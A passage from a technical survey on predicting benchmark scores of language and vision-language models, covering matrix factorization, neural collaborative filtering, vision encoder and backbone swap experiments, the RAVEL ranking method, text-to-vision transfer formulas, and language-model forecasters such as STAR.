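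It is also unclear which features the component test used. The main text describes embeddings of retrieved documents, but the appendix lists parameters and organisation for models, and category and difficulty for benchmarks. If the appendix is right, the gain came from these simple facts, and the retrieved text may not have been necessary.

Fitting the model to the whole matrix took only 8 to 12 minutes on an ordinary server without a GPU. However, for mixture-of-experts models with no known scores, adding the features made the forecasts worse than plain PMF's.

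### Neural networks with design factors

PMF can combine the hidden vectors only by multiplying and adding. *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu et al., 2024) combines them with a neural network instead, a technique called neural collaborative filtering. A network can learn, for example, that an ability affects a score only above some level.

They also gave the network 12 "design factors" for each model, including its family, parameter count, amount of training data, training compute, context window (how much text it can take in at once), batch size and number of layers. Four more factors describe each task, such as the ability it tests and how many worked examples the prompt contains. The network learns a vector for each factor and takes these vectors as input alongside the hidden vectors.

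The scores came from papers, model cards and public leaderboards. They covered 72 language models and 29 tasks, with 56% of the cells filled. The team hid 5% of the known scores and predicted them from the rest, with these results in points (the RMSE is the square root of their mean squared error):

| Method | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 9.5 | 14.7 |
| Neural network, no design factors | 8.9 | 12.6 |
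| Neural network with design factors | 7.9 | 11.2 |
| Neural network, design factors only | 8.6 | 13.2 |

The design factors reduced the error by about a point. Surprisingly, the network did nearly as well with the factors alone, without a hidden vector for the model. The test did not measure cold-start prediction, however, because other scores from the same models were in the training data. The 12 factors are often enough to identify a particular model, so the network could have learned to link details such as layer count to how well that model does. The held-out 5% was also only about 60 scores per run, though the team averaged over five runs.

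The team ran a proper cold start too. They took a dozen mostly large models, removed all of each one's scores, and predicted them from its design factors and from other models' results. Then they repeated the test with two of the scores restored. These are the mean absolute errors for six of the models:

| Model | No known scores | Two known scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| LLaMA 65B | 9.8 | 10.0 |
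| Yi 9B | 14.7 | 8.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 17.6 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| Gopher 280B | 30.8 | 23.6 |

The second figure for Llama 2 70B, one of the dozen models, appears to be a misprint. For the other eleven, the average error in a real cold start, with no known scores, was 16.5 points, about twice the 7.9 points of the main test. With two known scores, the average was 13.1 points. The error fell for eight models and rose for three, most of all for Gemma, perhaps because the two scores were chosen at random and could be unrepresentative.

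Another weakness is that Zhang and colleagues entered zero where a developer had not published a number such as GPU hours. The network therefore receives the same value for an undisclosed training budget as for no training at all. This matters most for closed models, whose developers publish the least.

Later comparisons have not favoured neural networks for this task. Zhao and colleagues tried deep matrix factorization, a related method, on their matrix. With 20% of the scores hidden, its RMSE on accuracy was 8.6 points, compared with 7.4 for PMF. With 80% hidden, its error was 28.9 points, compared with 15.6 for PMF. Zhao and colleagues suspect that neural networks need more data than a score matrix contains. Their matrix has about 19,000 cells, while film recommenders train on millions of ratings. Wang and colleagues found that neural collaborative filtering had a mean absolute error of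 8.9 points whether new models had 17 known scores or only one or two, while PMF's error fell to 5.0 points with 17 known scores.

### Differences within a family

Zhang and colleagues calculated *Shapley values* to find out which design factors mattered. A factor's Shapley value is the change in the network's error when that factor is added, averaged over every possible combination of the others. The influential factors included family, parameter count, training data, context window and batch size. The team suggests that family stands in for things nobody recorded, such as the quality of a developer's private data.

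A strong family factor improves the average forecast but can hide differences between models in the same family. This may have happened with Gopher 280B, the worst case in the table above. The matrix also contained five smaller Gopher models, but the largest had only 7.1 billion parameters, about one fortieth of Gopher 280B's count. The network could learn little from the name "Gopher" except that such models score badly. It could use the parameter count to correct for this, but its forecast was still off by 31 points. The forecast for LLaMA 65B, which had a sibling half its size, was off by 10.

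The problem is worse when siblings have identical features. For example, the only feature that differed among Tamura and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B descendants was whether a model was fine-tuned, merged or neither.

Zhao and colleagues' feature list has the same gap. It records both GPT-4o and the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o mini as GPT-4 family models of unknown size with an unknown encoder, so in a strict cold start, constrained PMF would give them the same forecast on every benchmark. It would also give identical forecasts for the Vicuna and Mistral editions of LLaVA 1.6 with 7 billion parameters, because the features include the size of the language backbone but not its name. In the Prismatic project, 23 models share a single feature row (7 billion parameters, CLIP encoder, Prismatic family). To distinguish them, a forecaster would have to add the features that their developers varied, such as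 image resolution, training length, training data and language backbone.

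## What a shared vision encoder or language backbone predicts

Two vision-language models from different developers can share a vision encoder or a language backbone. If one model already has scores, a forecaster can use its scores to predict the other's on benchmarks where the shared component determines the result.

### Swapping one part at a time

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change one part and keep the rest fixed. In *Mordal*, He, Jang and Chowdhury (2025) paired each of seven encoders with each of seven backbones of about 7 billion parameters and trained all 49 combinations on the same data, which took 5,439 GPU hours. The scores below are for four of the encoders and four of the backbones on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. The averages were calculated for this report.

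| Backbone | CLIP | SigLIP | DFN-CLIP | InternViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 54.8 | 53.0 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| Mistral | 50.9 | 50.5 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2 | 61.2 | 65.2 | 64.1 | 61.8 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3 | 58.2 | 60.1 | 58.8 | 57.0 | 58.5 |
| Average | 56.3 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 56.1 | 56.6 |

The backbone averages span almost 12 points and the encoder averages only about 1. VizWiz, which consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photos, gives a different picture:

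| Backbone | CLIP | SigLIP | DFN-CLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 41.2 | 44.8 | 34.4 | 40.1 |
| Mistral | 45.1 | 46.9 | 35.6 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2 | 43.3 | 44.6 | 38.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 35.2 | 37.1 |
| Average | 41.9 | 43.6 | 36.0 | 40.5 |

In this table, the encoder averages span 7.6 points and the backbone averages span 5.5. Adding InternViT, which the table omits, would widen the gap between encoders. InternViT scored 30.7 with Vicuna, and SigLIP beat it by 6 to 15 points across the four backbones.

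To find out what this is worth to a forecaster, hide one combination and predict it from the others. Take Qwen2 with SigLIP on AI2D, which scored 65.2. The other three Qwen2 models average 62.4, so a forecast based on the backbone is 2.8 points too low. The other three SigLIP models average 54.5, which is 10.7 points too low. Repeating this for every combination in the two tables gives these mean absolute errors:

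| Forecast for the hidden combination | AI2D | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all other combinations | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Average of those with the same encoder | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Average of those with the same backbone | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Separate effects of encoder and backbone, added | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Matching on the wrong part can be less accurate than ignoring the parts, as on AI2D, where the overall average was a better forecast than one based only on the encoder. When it is unclear which part matters, adding the encoder and backbone effects is the safest choice, because that forecast was close to the best on both benchmarks.

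These results also suggest why adding features to matrix factorization helped Zhao and colleagues so little. Their constrained PMF used the backbone's size as a feature, but not its name. All four backbones here are about the same size, so it would have treated them as nearly identical on a benchmark where they differ by 12 points.

### When the effect of one part depends on the other

Adding separate effects for the encoder and the backbone assumes that a better encoder adds the same number of points with any backbone. He et al. publish enough results to check this on six benchmarks, including GQA (questions about photos), ChartQA (charts), DocVQA (scanned documents) and ScienceQA (school science). The table gives the change in score from each swap.

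| Benchmark | CLIP to SigLIP, with Vicuna | CLIP to SigLIP, with Llama 3 | Vicuna to Llama 3, with CLIP | Vicuna to Llama 3, with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | +4.9 | +0.6 | −5.7 | −10.0 |
| VizWiz | +3.6 | +0.2 | −3.3 | −6.7 |
| ChartQA | +0.2 | +0.1 | −4.9 | −5.0 |
| DocVQA | −3.5 | +0.1 | −10.3 | −6.7 |
| ScienceQA | −1.9 | +2.8 | +5.3 | +10.0 |
| AI2D | −1.8 | +1.9 | +3.4 | +7.1 |

On GQA, SigLIP's advantage over CLIP almost disappears with Llama 3. On ScienceQA and AI2D, SigLIP is worse than CLIP with one backbone and better with the other. Some of this may be noise. Elsewhere in the paper, CLIP with Vicuna scores 67.6 on ScienceQA instead of 70.4, a gap as large as the encoder effects on that benchmark.

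The backbone effects are larger and keep the same sign with both encoders, but the newer backbone doesn't always score higher. Llama 3 is newer than Vicuna but scored lower on four of the six benchmarks, possibly because the training data and model design came from LLaVA-1.5, which was built on Vicuna.

Fine-tuning the same four combinations separately for GQA, ChartQA and ScienceQA did not change which one was best on each benchmark. The gap between best and worst stayed at about 11 points on GQA and ScienceQA but shrank from 5.1 to 3.4 points on ChartQA.

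On six of the seven benchmarks, the best of the 49 combinations of encoder and backbone used SigLIP. The winning combinations across all seven benchmarks used four different backbones, so a developer could choose an encoder fairly confidently but still not know which backbone to use.

Such a developer can also train each candidate on a little data and extrapolate, which Mordal automates. It first groups encoders and backbones that represent the benchmark's data in similar ways, tries one candidate from each group, and drops the weak groups early. It then forecasts how the remaining candidates will score by assuming that each doubling of the training data cuts the error rate by the same proportion. If one doubling cuts a candidate's error from 50% to 45%, the forecast after two more is 45% × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 36%. Mordal found the best combination on six of the seven benchmarks in roughly a tenth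 of the computing time of the full search. On ChartQA, its choice scored 18.6, while the best combination scored 20.2.

### Seventy encoders with three backbones

Yang, Tang and colleagues ran a much larger swap experiment in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (October 2026). They paired 70 encoders with three small backbones and trained all 210 models with one recipe. They count the same encoder at two image resolutions as two encoders. The encoders were frozen, so training did not change their weights. Each model's overall score is its average on 11 benchmarks.

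| Backbone | Best encoder | Average encoder | Worst encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.0 | 44.2 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.6 | 41.4 | 28.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 45.9 | 36.5 | 23.8 |

The choice of encoder changed the overall score by 22 to 28 points, and the choice of backbone changed the average by about 8. This seems to reverse the AI2D result, but the encoders tested were different. He and colleagues' four encoders are all popular choices for vision-language models, whereas the 70 encoders here include tiny ones, old ones and many trained without any text. Even among the 43 trained on images paired with text, scores with Qwen2.5 ranged over 17 points.

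The overall score hides large differences between benchmarks. The next table compares the encoders with the best and worst overall scores when paired with Qwen2.5. The strong encoder is a high-resolution version of SigLIP 2, and the weak encoder is a tiny model called EUPE ViT-T. The last column shows the strong encoder with a different backbone.

| Benchmark | Strong encoder, Qwen2.5 | Weak encoder, Qwen2.5 | Strong encoder, SmolLM2 |
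|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 65.5 | 60.7 | 53.1 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 36.1 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| GQA | 55.5 | 34.8 | 47.3 |
| TextVQA (reading text in photos) | 47.8 | 9.2 | 40.9 |
| COCO (writing captions) | 85.1 | 5.9 | 47.3 |

Replacing the best encoder with the worst lowered ScienceQA scores by less than 5 points, probably because a model can answer many of the questions without much detail from the image. Changing the backbone lowered them by 12. On TextVQA, the encoder made a difference of 39 points and the backbone 7. This matches the contrast between AI2D and VizWiz. As a rough rule, a forecaster can start from models with the same backbone for tests of knowledge, and from models with the same encoder for tests of visual perception.

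The two captioning benchmarks also have an outsized influence on the overall score, accounting for over 40% of the gap between the strong and weak encoders. They compare the model's captions with ones that people wrote, on a scale that isn't a percentage. For forecasting question answering, the individual benchmark scores are more useful than the overall score.

### Does an encoder's rank carry over to a new backbone?

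The ranking of vision encoders stays mostly the same when the language backbone changes. In Yang and colleagues' full results for 70 encoders, the rank correlation is 0.89 between the rankings with Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, 0.88 between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2, and 0.86 between Qwen3 and SmolLM2.

An encoder's score with Qwen2.5 also helps predict its score with Qwen3. On average, encoders scored 2.8 points lower with Qwen3. A forecaster who knew this difference and subtracted it from each encoder's Qwen2.5 score would miss the Qwen3 score by 2.2 points on average. Predicting the Qwen3 average for every encoder would miss by 5.3 points.

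A few of the misses are very large. SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 appears in the study at three image resolutions:

| Image width in pixels | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50.8 | 49.1 | 42.4 |
| 384 | 53.0 | 52.6 | 45.9 |
| 512 | 54.5 | 39.2 | 35.8 |

At 512 pixels, this encoder ranked third with Qwen2.5 but 44th with Qwen3 and 37th with SmolLM2. The drop was largest on reading tasks. With Qwen3, its TextVQA score was 45 at 384 pixels and 12 at 512. Sharper images should not make text harder to read, so the training runs may have gone wrong. The largest MetaCLIP 2 encoders show a similar drop in one case, from 50.9 with Qwen2.5 to 40.5 with Qwen3. The paper reports only one result for each pair, so we can't tell whether these encoders work poorly with some backbones or whether a second run would have scored higher.

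A different encoder came first with each of the three backbones, although two of those encoders were SigLIP 2 models. A rank correlation near 0.9 is high enough to separate strong encoders from weak ones but not to pick the best of several strong ones.

### RAVEL: ranking encoders that nobody has used yet

A newly released encoder has no results with any backbone. Yang and colleagues propose RAVEL, which ranks such encoders without training a vision-language model. They assume that an encoder suits a language model if both treat the same scenes as similar.

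The method starts with 1,000 images and their captions. The encoder supplies its patch vectors for each image, and the language model turns each caption into a single vector. RAVEL then finds the 100 images that the encoder places nearest to each image, and the 100 captions that the language model places nearest to the matching caption. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

S = (1/n) × Σ |Nᵥ(i) ∩ Nₜ(i)| / k,

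where n is the number of image-caption pairs, k is the number of neighbours, and Nᵥ(i) and Nₜ(i) are the neighbours of pair i among the images and the captions. Suppose k is 3 and one picture shows a dog on a beach. If its nearest images are numbers 4, 9 and 12 and its caption's nearest captions are 9, 12 and 30, the lists share two of three entries and the overlap is 0.67. With 100 neighbours out of about 1,000, unrelated lists would overlap by about 0.1.

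Earlier researchers had already used this overlap, under the name MutualNN. Yang and colleagues changed how it measures nearness in two ways. The first change is *whitening*. An encoder's vectors often vary a lot along a few directions and very little along the rest, so those few directions decide which images count as near. Whitening rescales the directions to have similar variance:

z′ = (Λ + εI)^(−1/2) Uᵀ(z − μ).

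Here z is the original vector and μ is the average vector. The matrix U contains the directions, and Λ contains the variance along each one. Without the small constant ε, a direction with a variance of one millionth would be stretched 1,000 times, though it may be mostly noise. Setting ε to 0.0001 limits the stretch to about 100 times.

The second change is to compare images patch by patch. RAVEL matches each patch in one image to the most similar patch in the other, averages those similarities, and does the same in the opposite direction. Averaging all the patches in an image would mix the features of a motorcycle with those of the street behind it.

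Whitening accounted for most of the improvement over plain overlap. Averaged over the three backbones, the rank correlation with the trained models' scores rose from 0.19 for plain overlap in this set-up to 0.78 with whitening, and to 0.85 with patch matching as well.

The next table compares RAVEL with two alternatives. *Linear probing* trains a simple classifier on the encoder's vectors and uses its accuracy at labelling images, without using the language model. *Alignment probing* trains a small layer between the encoder and the language model and tests how well it matches images to captions. The last row takes each encoder's rank from the trained models that use one of the other two backbones.

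| Basis for the ranking | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Alignment probing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| RAVEL | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Results with another backbone | 0.86–0.89 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.86–0.88 |

RAVEL clearly beats the other shortcuts, but an encoder's existing results with a different backbone are at least as informative as RAVEL for Qwen3 and SmolLM2, and about as informative for Qwen2.5. RAVEL is therefore most useful when an encoder is too new to have such results. It only ranks encoders, so a forecaster who needs a score still has to compare the new encoder with others whose scores are known.

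The correlations may be somewhat inflated, because Yang and colleagues compared their design choices on the same 210 models used for the final figures, and because a pool that includes such poor encoders is easier to rank than a shortlist of good ones. Results were weaker within one narrow group, the encoders that convert images into discrete codes. The ordinary correlation between RAVEL's values and the real scores was 0.52 to 0.74 for these encoders, though there were only five of them.

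The team's second method, CKA-X, predicts a new encoder's benchmark scores partly from its similarity to encoders whose scores are known. It measures how similarly the encoders arrange the same set of images, combines this with two measures of fit to the language model, and learns from the known encoders how these measures relate to scores. With eight known encoders, the rank correlations were only 0.36 to 0.51. With 64, they reached 0.69 to 0.85, still no better than RAVEL's results without any known scores.

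### Failures that come with the encoder

A language backbone gets information about an image only from the vectors it receives. If a frozen encoder produced identical vectors for two different pictures, every model built on it would give the same answer to a question about either picture, and would be wrong about at least one whenever the correct answers differ. In practice, the vectors are only nearly identical, so training can sometimes enable the projector to use the small difference between them.

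In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched for pairs of images that CLIP represents almost identically but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, represents differently. They then wrote questions about the visible differences and published them as a benchmark called MMVP. The pairs help a forecaster predict which questions a model will fail, whereas an average score predicts only how many. For a recent model, the prediction holds only if its encoder still represents the two images almost identically, which anyone with the encoder's weights can check by comparing the images' vectors.

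DINOv2 has a blind spot of its own, and Yang and colleagues' results show how reliably it passes from model to model. These are TextVQA scores for three frozen encoders:

| Encoder | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 So400m/14, 384 pixels | 46.6 | 47.3 | 42.0 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 32.6 | 32.9 | 25.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 10.1 |

The study pairs four sizes of DINOv2 with the three backbones, and all 12 combinations scored between 9 and 11 on TextVQA. Neither a larger DINOv2 nor a different backbone helped, so a forecaster could have predicted any one score from the others to within about 2 points.

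With the two Qwen backbones, the largest DINOv2 did poorly on TextVQA but not on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in the picture. It scored 88.8 on POPE with Qwen2.5 and 87.5 with Qwen3, only 1 and 4 points below the SigLIP 2 encoder in the table. A forecaster who saw only those two scores would have no reason to expect trouble with text. With SmolLM2, however, DINOv2 was 17 points behind SigLIP 2 on POPE too.

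Encoders from different developers can also share weaknesses if they represent images similarly. He and colleagues measured this on VizWiz photos, using a similarity score that is 1 when two encoders arrange the images in the same way. CLIP and SigLIP had a similarity of 0.79, and DFN-CLIP and InternViT had 0.72, while encoders from different pairs had about 0.5. With Vicuna as the backbone, CLIP and SigLIP scored 41.2 and 44.8, and DFN-CLIP and InternViT scored 34.4 and 30.7. DFN-CLIP behaved more like InternViT even though it shares a name and training method with CLIP, so names were a poor guide in this case. Similarity can help identify which existing models to compare with, but the team warns that it does not directly predict a score.

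### Predicting from the backbone's text scores

A forecaster may know a language backbone's scores on text benchmarks but have no vision-language model that uses it. In *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a formula for this case. They trained more than 150 vision-language models from 34 backbones in seven families, using the same initial SigLIP encoder and training recipe for all of them.

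They first reduce the backbone's text results to one capability score, S, using principal component analysis as Ruan and colleagues did. Three components captured over 95% of the variation, and the program combines them using the weights that best predict multimodal performance. The prediction for average accuracy on 35 image benchmarks is then

P = A × S + B × ln D + P₀, where B = B₀ − Bₘ × S.

D is the amount of multimodal training data in billions of tokens, and P₀ is a constant. The team calls A the *transfer* rate because it measures how much of the backbone's text ability carries over to images. B is the *absorption* rate, which measures the benefit from additional image training. The term Bₘ × S makes this benefit smaller for stronger backbones.

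For base models, which have not been tuned to follow instructions, the fitted values are A = 0.212, B₀ = 0.0160 and Bₘ = 0.0078, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Compare two backbones with capability scores of 0 and 0.3. After 12.5 billion tokens, the stronger one leads by

0.3 × (0.212 − 0.0078 × ln 12.5) ≈ 0.058,

or 5.8 points. Quadrupling the data to 50 billion tokens adds 2.2 points to the weaker model and 1.9 to the stronger one, so the lead shrinks to 5.4 points. In this recipe, choosing a better backbone is worth considerably more than training on four times as much data.

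The benefit of extra data varies with the task. When the team fitted the formula separately to different kinds of benchmark, quadrupling the data raised scores by about 3.6 points on document questions but only 1 point on a group of benchmarks that mainly test for hallucination and instruction following.

### How accurate the formula was

Li and colleagues fitted the formula to 32 backbones, with an average error of 1.29 points. They then predicted models built on the two versions of Qwen2.5-72B, which are far larger than any backbone in the fit. The errors in points were:

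| Forecast | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 12.5 billion tokens | 1.92 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy over the whole training run | 2.06 | 0.39 |
| Whole run, with the same absorption rate for all backbones | 2.37 | 0.48 |

These errors are small for such a large jump in size. The fit included no other Qwen2.5 models, but it did include eight smaller Qwen3 models of ordinary design, which are closely related to the test backbone. The target was also an average over 35 benchmarks, so errors on individual benchmarks partly cancel out.

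Some text benchmarks correlate very strongly with particular image benchmarks and might have accounted for most of the forecast's accuracy. Removing them raised the error on the 72B models only from 1.23 to 1.57 points, so the forecast doesn't depend mainly on a few near-duplicates of the target.

In another test, the team left out the Qwen3, DeepSeek, Falcon3 and Gemma 2 families one at a time and predicted their results from the remaining families. The predictions were close to the real scores apart from a few visible misses, but the paper gives no error figures for this test. Differences between families may explain some of the error. In separate fits, the transfer rate was 0.36 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen3, so the same improvement on text benchmarks was worth almost 50% more in Llama than in Qwen3. Ordinary scaling curves have the same problem when families share a slope.

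Li and colleagues also argue, on weak evidence, that high scores on certain text benchmarks are a bad sign. Those benchmarks got negative weights in the formula, and the team suggests that some developers have optimised for them. But when the team refitted the formula under six different conditions, the weight on a test of Boolean expressions, originally the most negative, was positive in four. The weight on a word-sorting test, also originally negative, was positive in five. Only six of the 40 text benchmarks had consistently negative weights. When predictors are this closely correlated, the formula can forecast well even though the weight on any single test means little.

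A backbone's text scores also help predict the image scores of released models, but less precisely. The team compared 17 well-known vision-language models with their backbones, using published results from the OpenCompass leaderboard. The rank correlation between text and image averages was 0.79. A backbone text score 10 points higher corresponded to an image score only about 2.3 points higher. The models' developers used different encoders, data and training recipes, and an outside forecaster seldom knows enough about these differences to correct for them.

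### Base or instruction-tuned backbones

Many backbones come in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, and a forecaster has to know which one the new model uses. In Li and colleagues' detailed results, instruction-tuned versions often start ahead, but base versions gain more from additional image training and may overtake them later. The paper's abstract states without this qualification that base versions make better backbones.

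| Backbone | Estimated point at which the base version overtakes |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Already ahead |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 85 billion tokens |
| Gemma 2-9B | 235 billion tokens |
| Falcon3-3B | No realistic amount |
| Falcon3-10B | Never; the instruction-tuned version gains faster |

Among the pairs in which the base version gains faster, the median point at which it overtakes the instruction-tuned version was about 141 billion tokens. The batch-size experiments stopped at around 50 billion, so many of these crossing points are probably extrapolations. For a small project that trains on a few billion tokens, the instruction-tuned version is usually the better guess. Qwen2.5-VL was trained on 4.1 trillion tokens, far past the median crossing point, but a logarithmic curve fitted to much shorter runs may not hold at that scale.

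### Retrained encoders and models without one

All three experiments used controlled recipes, and commercial models differ from them in ways that make forecasts based on shared parts less reliable. The most common difference is further training. Yang and colleagues froze the encoders, so every model with DINOv2 had the same encoder weights. A developer who trains the encoder with the rest of the model may repair a weakness such as DINOv2's difficulty with text, but the documentation would still list the encoder under the same name.

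Even controlled studies can be unclear about whether the encoder stays fixed. Li and colleagues describe their encoder as fixed, but their training settings list the full model as trainable in the second stage. If the settings are right, each of their models has a slightly different encoder, and the formula's predictions include the effects of that extra encoder training.

Resolution also affects document scores. With Qwen2.5, SigLIP 2 So400m/16 scored 17.5 on DocVQA at 256 pixels, 22.5 at 384 and 26.2 at 512, while MMMU scores hardly changed. Many recent models also cut large images into tiles and encode each tile separately, which gives the encoder more detail. Li and colleagues' models do this, but Yang and colleagues' do not, so their low document scores shouldn't be carried over to a model that uses tiles.

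The size of the backbone may also affect the ranking of encoders. Yang and colleagues used backbones with at most 1.7 billion parameters. When He and colleagues repeated part of their search with backbones of 2 to 3 billion parameters, Mordal's rankings became less accurate on all three benchmarks tested. On ScienceQA, a version of Kendall's rank correlation that gives the top places more weight fell from 0.96 to 0.74. The team suspects that small models behave less consistently. If so, rankings from small backbones are not a reliable way to predict rankings for large ones. Li and colleagues tested a 72-billion-parameter backbone, but with only one encoder, so none of the three studies shows how an encoder's advantage changes at that size.

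Some models, such as Fuyu-8B, have no separate encoder. In these *early-fusion* models, a single network handles images and text from the first layer. Li and colleagues did not test their formula on such designs, and RAVEL can't rank them because there is no encoder to examine. If the developer started from a known language model, its text scores may help, but nobody has measured how well they transfer. If the developer trained the whole network from scratch on images and text together, there is no shared component, so the forecaster has to rely on earlier models in the same family.

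## Forecasts by language models that read about the new model

A new model's documentation often contains facts that don't fit into a score matrix, such as a new source of training data or a change of language backbone. An expert can use these facts to adjust a forecast, and researchers have tried to get language models to do the same. They put information about the new model and the benchmark into a prompt, and the language model outputs a predicted score and a short explanation. Accuracy depends heavily on whether the prompt also includes other models' scores.

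### Forecasts from a description alone

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 results from research papers. They used a language model to describe each experiment's task, data source, scoring rule and prompting method, along with anything that made the task hard. They removed the benchmark's name and all results from the descriptions. The forecasting model received the description and the name of the tested model, but no scores. It replied with a score from 0 to 100, brief reasons and a confidence rating.

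One pair of descriptions covered word puzzles from a radio show. GPT-4o solved 65% of the puzzles that callers answer live on air, but 6% of the weekly challenges that listeners have days to solve. The forecasts were 68% and 14%.

Most forecasts were less accurate. The table gives the mean absolute error in points.

| Forecaster | Papers from 2023–2024 | Papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the scores | 21.4 | 23.0 |
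| Scores of experiments with similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-5's error of 15 points was about a third lower than the error from predicting the average score, but it is still too large for most decisions. People find the task hard too. Seven doctoral students made 140 forecasts from the same kind of description and missed by 19.6 points on average, compared with 21.7 for predicting the mean of those scores.

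GPT-5 was better at comparisons. When a paper had tested one model on several parts of a benchmark under the same conditions, GPT-5 ranked the parts by score correctly much more often than chance, especially when the scores were far apart. About a third of its 100 largest errors came from forecasting too close to the score from random guessing, and another third came from underestimating how mistakes build up over a task with many steps.

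Searching for related papers cut GPT-5's error slightly, from 14.7 to 14.0 points, but Qwen3's error rose from 19.6 to 20.8. GPT-5 made about three searches per forecast and Qwen3 fewer than one.

These results test forecasts for new benchmarks, not new models. The tested model was always GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Both are older than GPT-5, so GPT-5's training data probably contained a great deal about their strengths and weaknesses, whereas no such record exists for a newly released model.

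Wang and colleagues ran a closer test on models released from January 2025 onwards, as a baseline for STAR. A language model given only benchmark descriptions had an error of 16.6 points, worse than the global mean's 13.0. Adding retrieved documents about the new model reduced the error to 9.3 points, slightly better than the mean of means at 9.7. But the forecasts ranked the models much less accurately, with a rank correlation of about 0.53 compared with 0.85 for the mean of means.

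### Does the model's name help?

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) measured how much knowing the names of the model and benchmark improves a language model's forecasts. They built a matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled, and hid half of each model's scores. For each hidden score, they found the five other models with scores on that benchmark whose results correlated most strongly with the target model's visible scores. They gave GPT-5.5 these five examples and asked it to predict the hidden score. One version of the prompt named the models and benchmarks, and the other used anonymous labels.

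They compared both versions with BenchPress, their own matrix factorization method, which uses no names.

| Forecaster | Median absolute error (points) | Median percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, real names | 3.50 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.5, anonymous labels | 4.70 | 7.9% |
| BenchPress | 4.63 | 7.8% |

These are medians, which a few very large misses hardly affect, so they can't be compared directly with the mean errors elsewhere.

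Giving GPT-5.5 the real names of models and benchmarks reduced its prediction error by 1.2 points, or about a quarter. Without them, it was no more accurate than BenchPress, which fills in the whole score matrix at once and needs no paid queries. The names could help GPT-5.5 use information about what a benchmark tests or about a model's reputation, or they could help it recall the score itself. The experiment hid model and benchmark names together, so it can't separate these explanations. Recall is plausible because the matrix includes models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose scores have been online for years.

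For a new model, knowing the name could therefore help by less than 1.2 points. It could also help by more, because half of each model's scores were visible here, and the name helps more when no scores are known. Comparing the benefit for models released before and after GPT-5.5's training data ended would help settle this.

### How STAR corrects a statistical estimate

STAR starts with a forecast from constrained PMF and uses a language model, GPT-5.1, to correct it. This takes three calls for each score:

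1. **Comparison with the family.** GPT-5.1 receives the statistical estimate, the retrieved text about the new model and the family's known scores on the benchmark. It picks out a reference score and assesses whether the changes since that version should matter on this benchmark.
2. **Comparison with similar models.** It receives the scores of models with similar results, whatever their family, and checks whether the estimate is out of line with them.
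3. **Correction.** It combines the two analyses into a correction Δ, a confidence c between 0 and 1, and an explanation.

The final forecast is

r̃ = r̂ + c × Δ,

where r̂ is the statistical estimate. A correction of −10 points with a confidence of 0.7 lowers the forecast by 7 points. GPT-5.1 is supposed to report higher confidence when the evidence agrees, when family scores are available, or when the statistical estimate is very uncertain. The last condition makes sense because c measures trust in the correction, and a shaky estimate leaves more room for one. But GPT-5.1 simply writes down both numbers. No formula sets c according to how accurate past corrections were.

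Wang and colleagues illustrate the process with InternVL3-78B on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test of image understanding. The statistical estimate was 95.65. An earlier model in the family, InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, had scored 88.4, and similar models of about the same size had scored 86.8 to 88.2. STAR lowered the forecast by 7 points to 88.65, which was within 0.15 points of the real score. This was much closer than the statistical estimate, but the earlier model's score was also within 0.4 points of the real one.

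The second step is less reliable in a strict cold start, where the new model has no scores and STAR can use only its own statistical predictions to choose similar models. If those predictions are wrong, STAR may compare the new model with the wrong group, making a bad estimate look reasonable.

### What each step adds

Wang and colleagues added the steps one at a time, in the test where new models had an average of 1.4 known scores. They summarise the results in a *total score*, which is the average of three ranking measures minus the average of two error measures. The ranking measures are Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, both rescaled to run from 0 to 100%, and the percentage of predictions whose rank is within three places of the true one. The error measures are MAE and RMSE. For the full system, this gives

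(96.10 + 88.64 + 38.23)/3 − (8.75 + 5.69)/2 = 74.32 − 7.22 = 67.10.

| System | MAE | RMSE | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical stage only | 6.47 | 9.95 | 64.05 |
| With a correction but no structured evidence | 6.31 | 9.68 | 64.26 |
| With family evidence | 6.12 | 9.42 | 65.05 |
| With similar models as well | 5.92 | 9.15 | 66.02 |
| With explicit reasoning (full STAR) | 5.69 | 8.75 | 67.10 |

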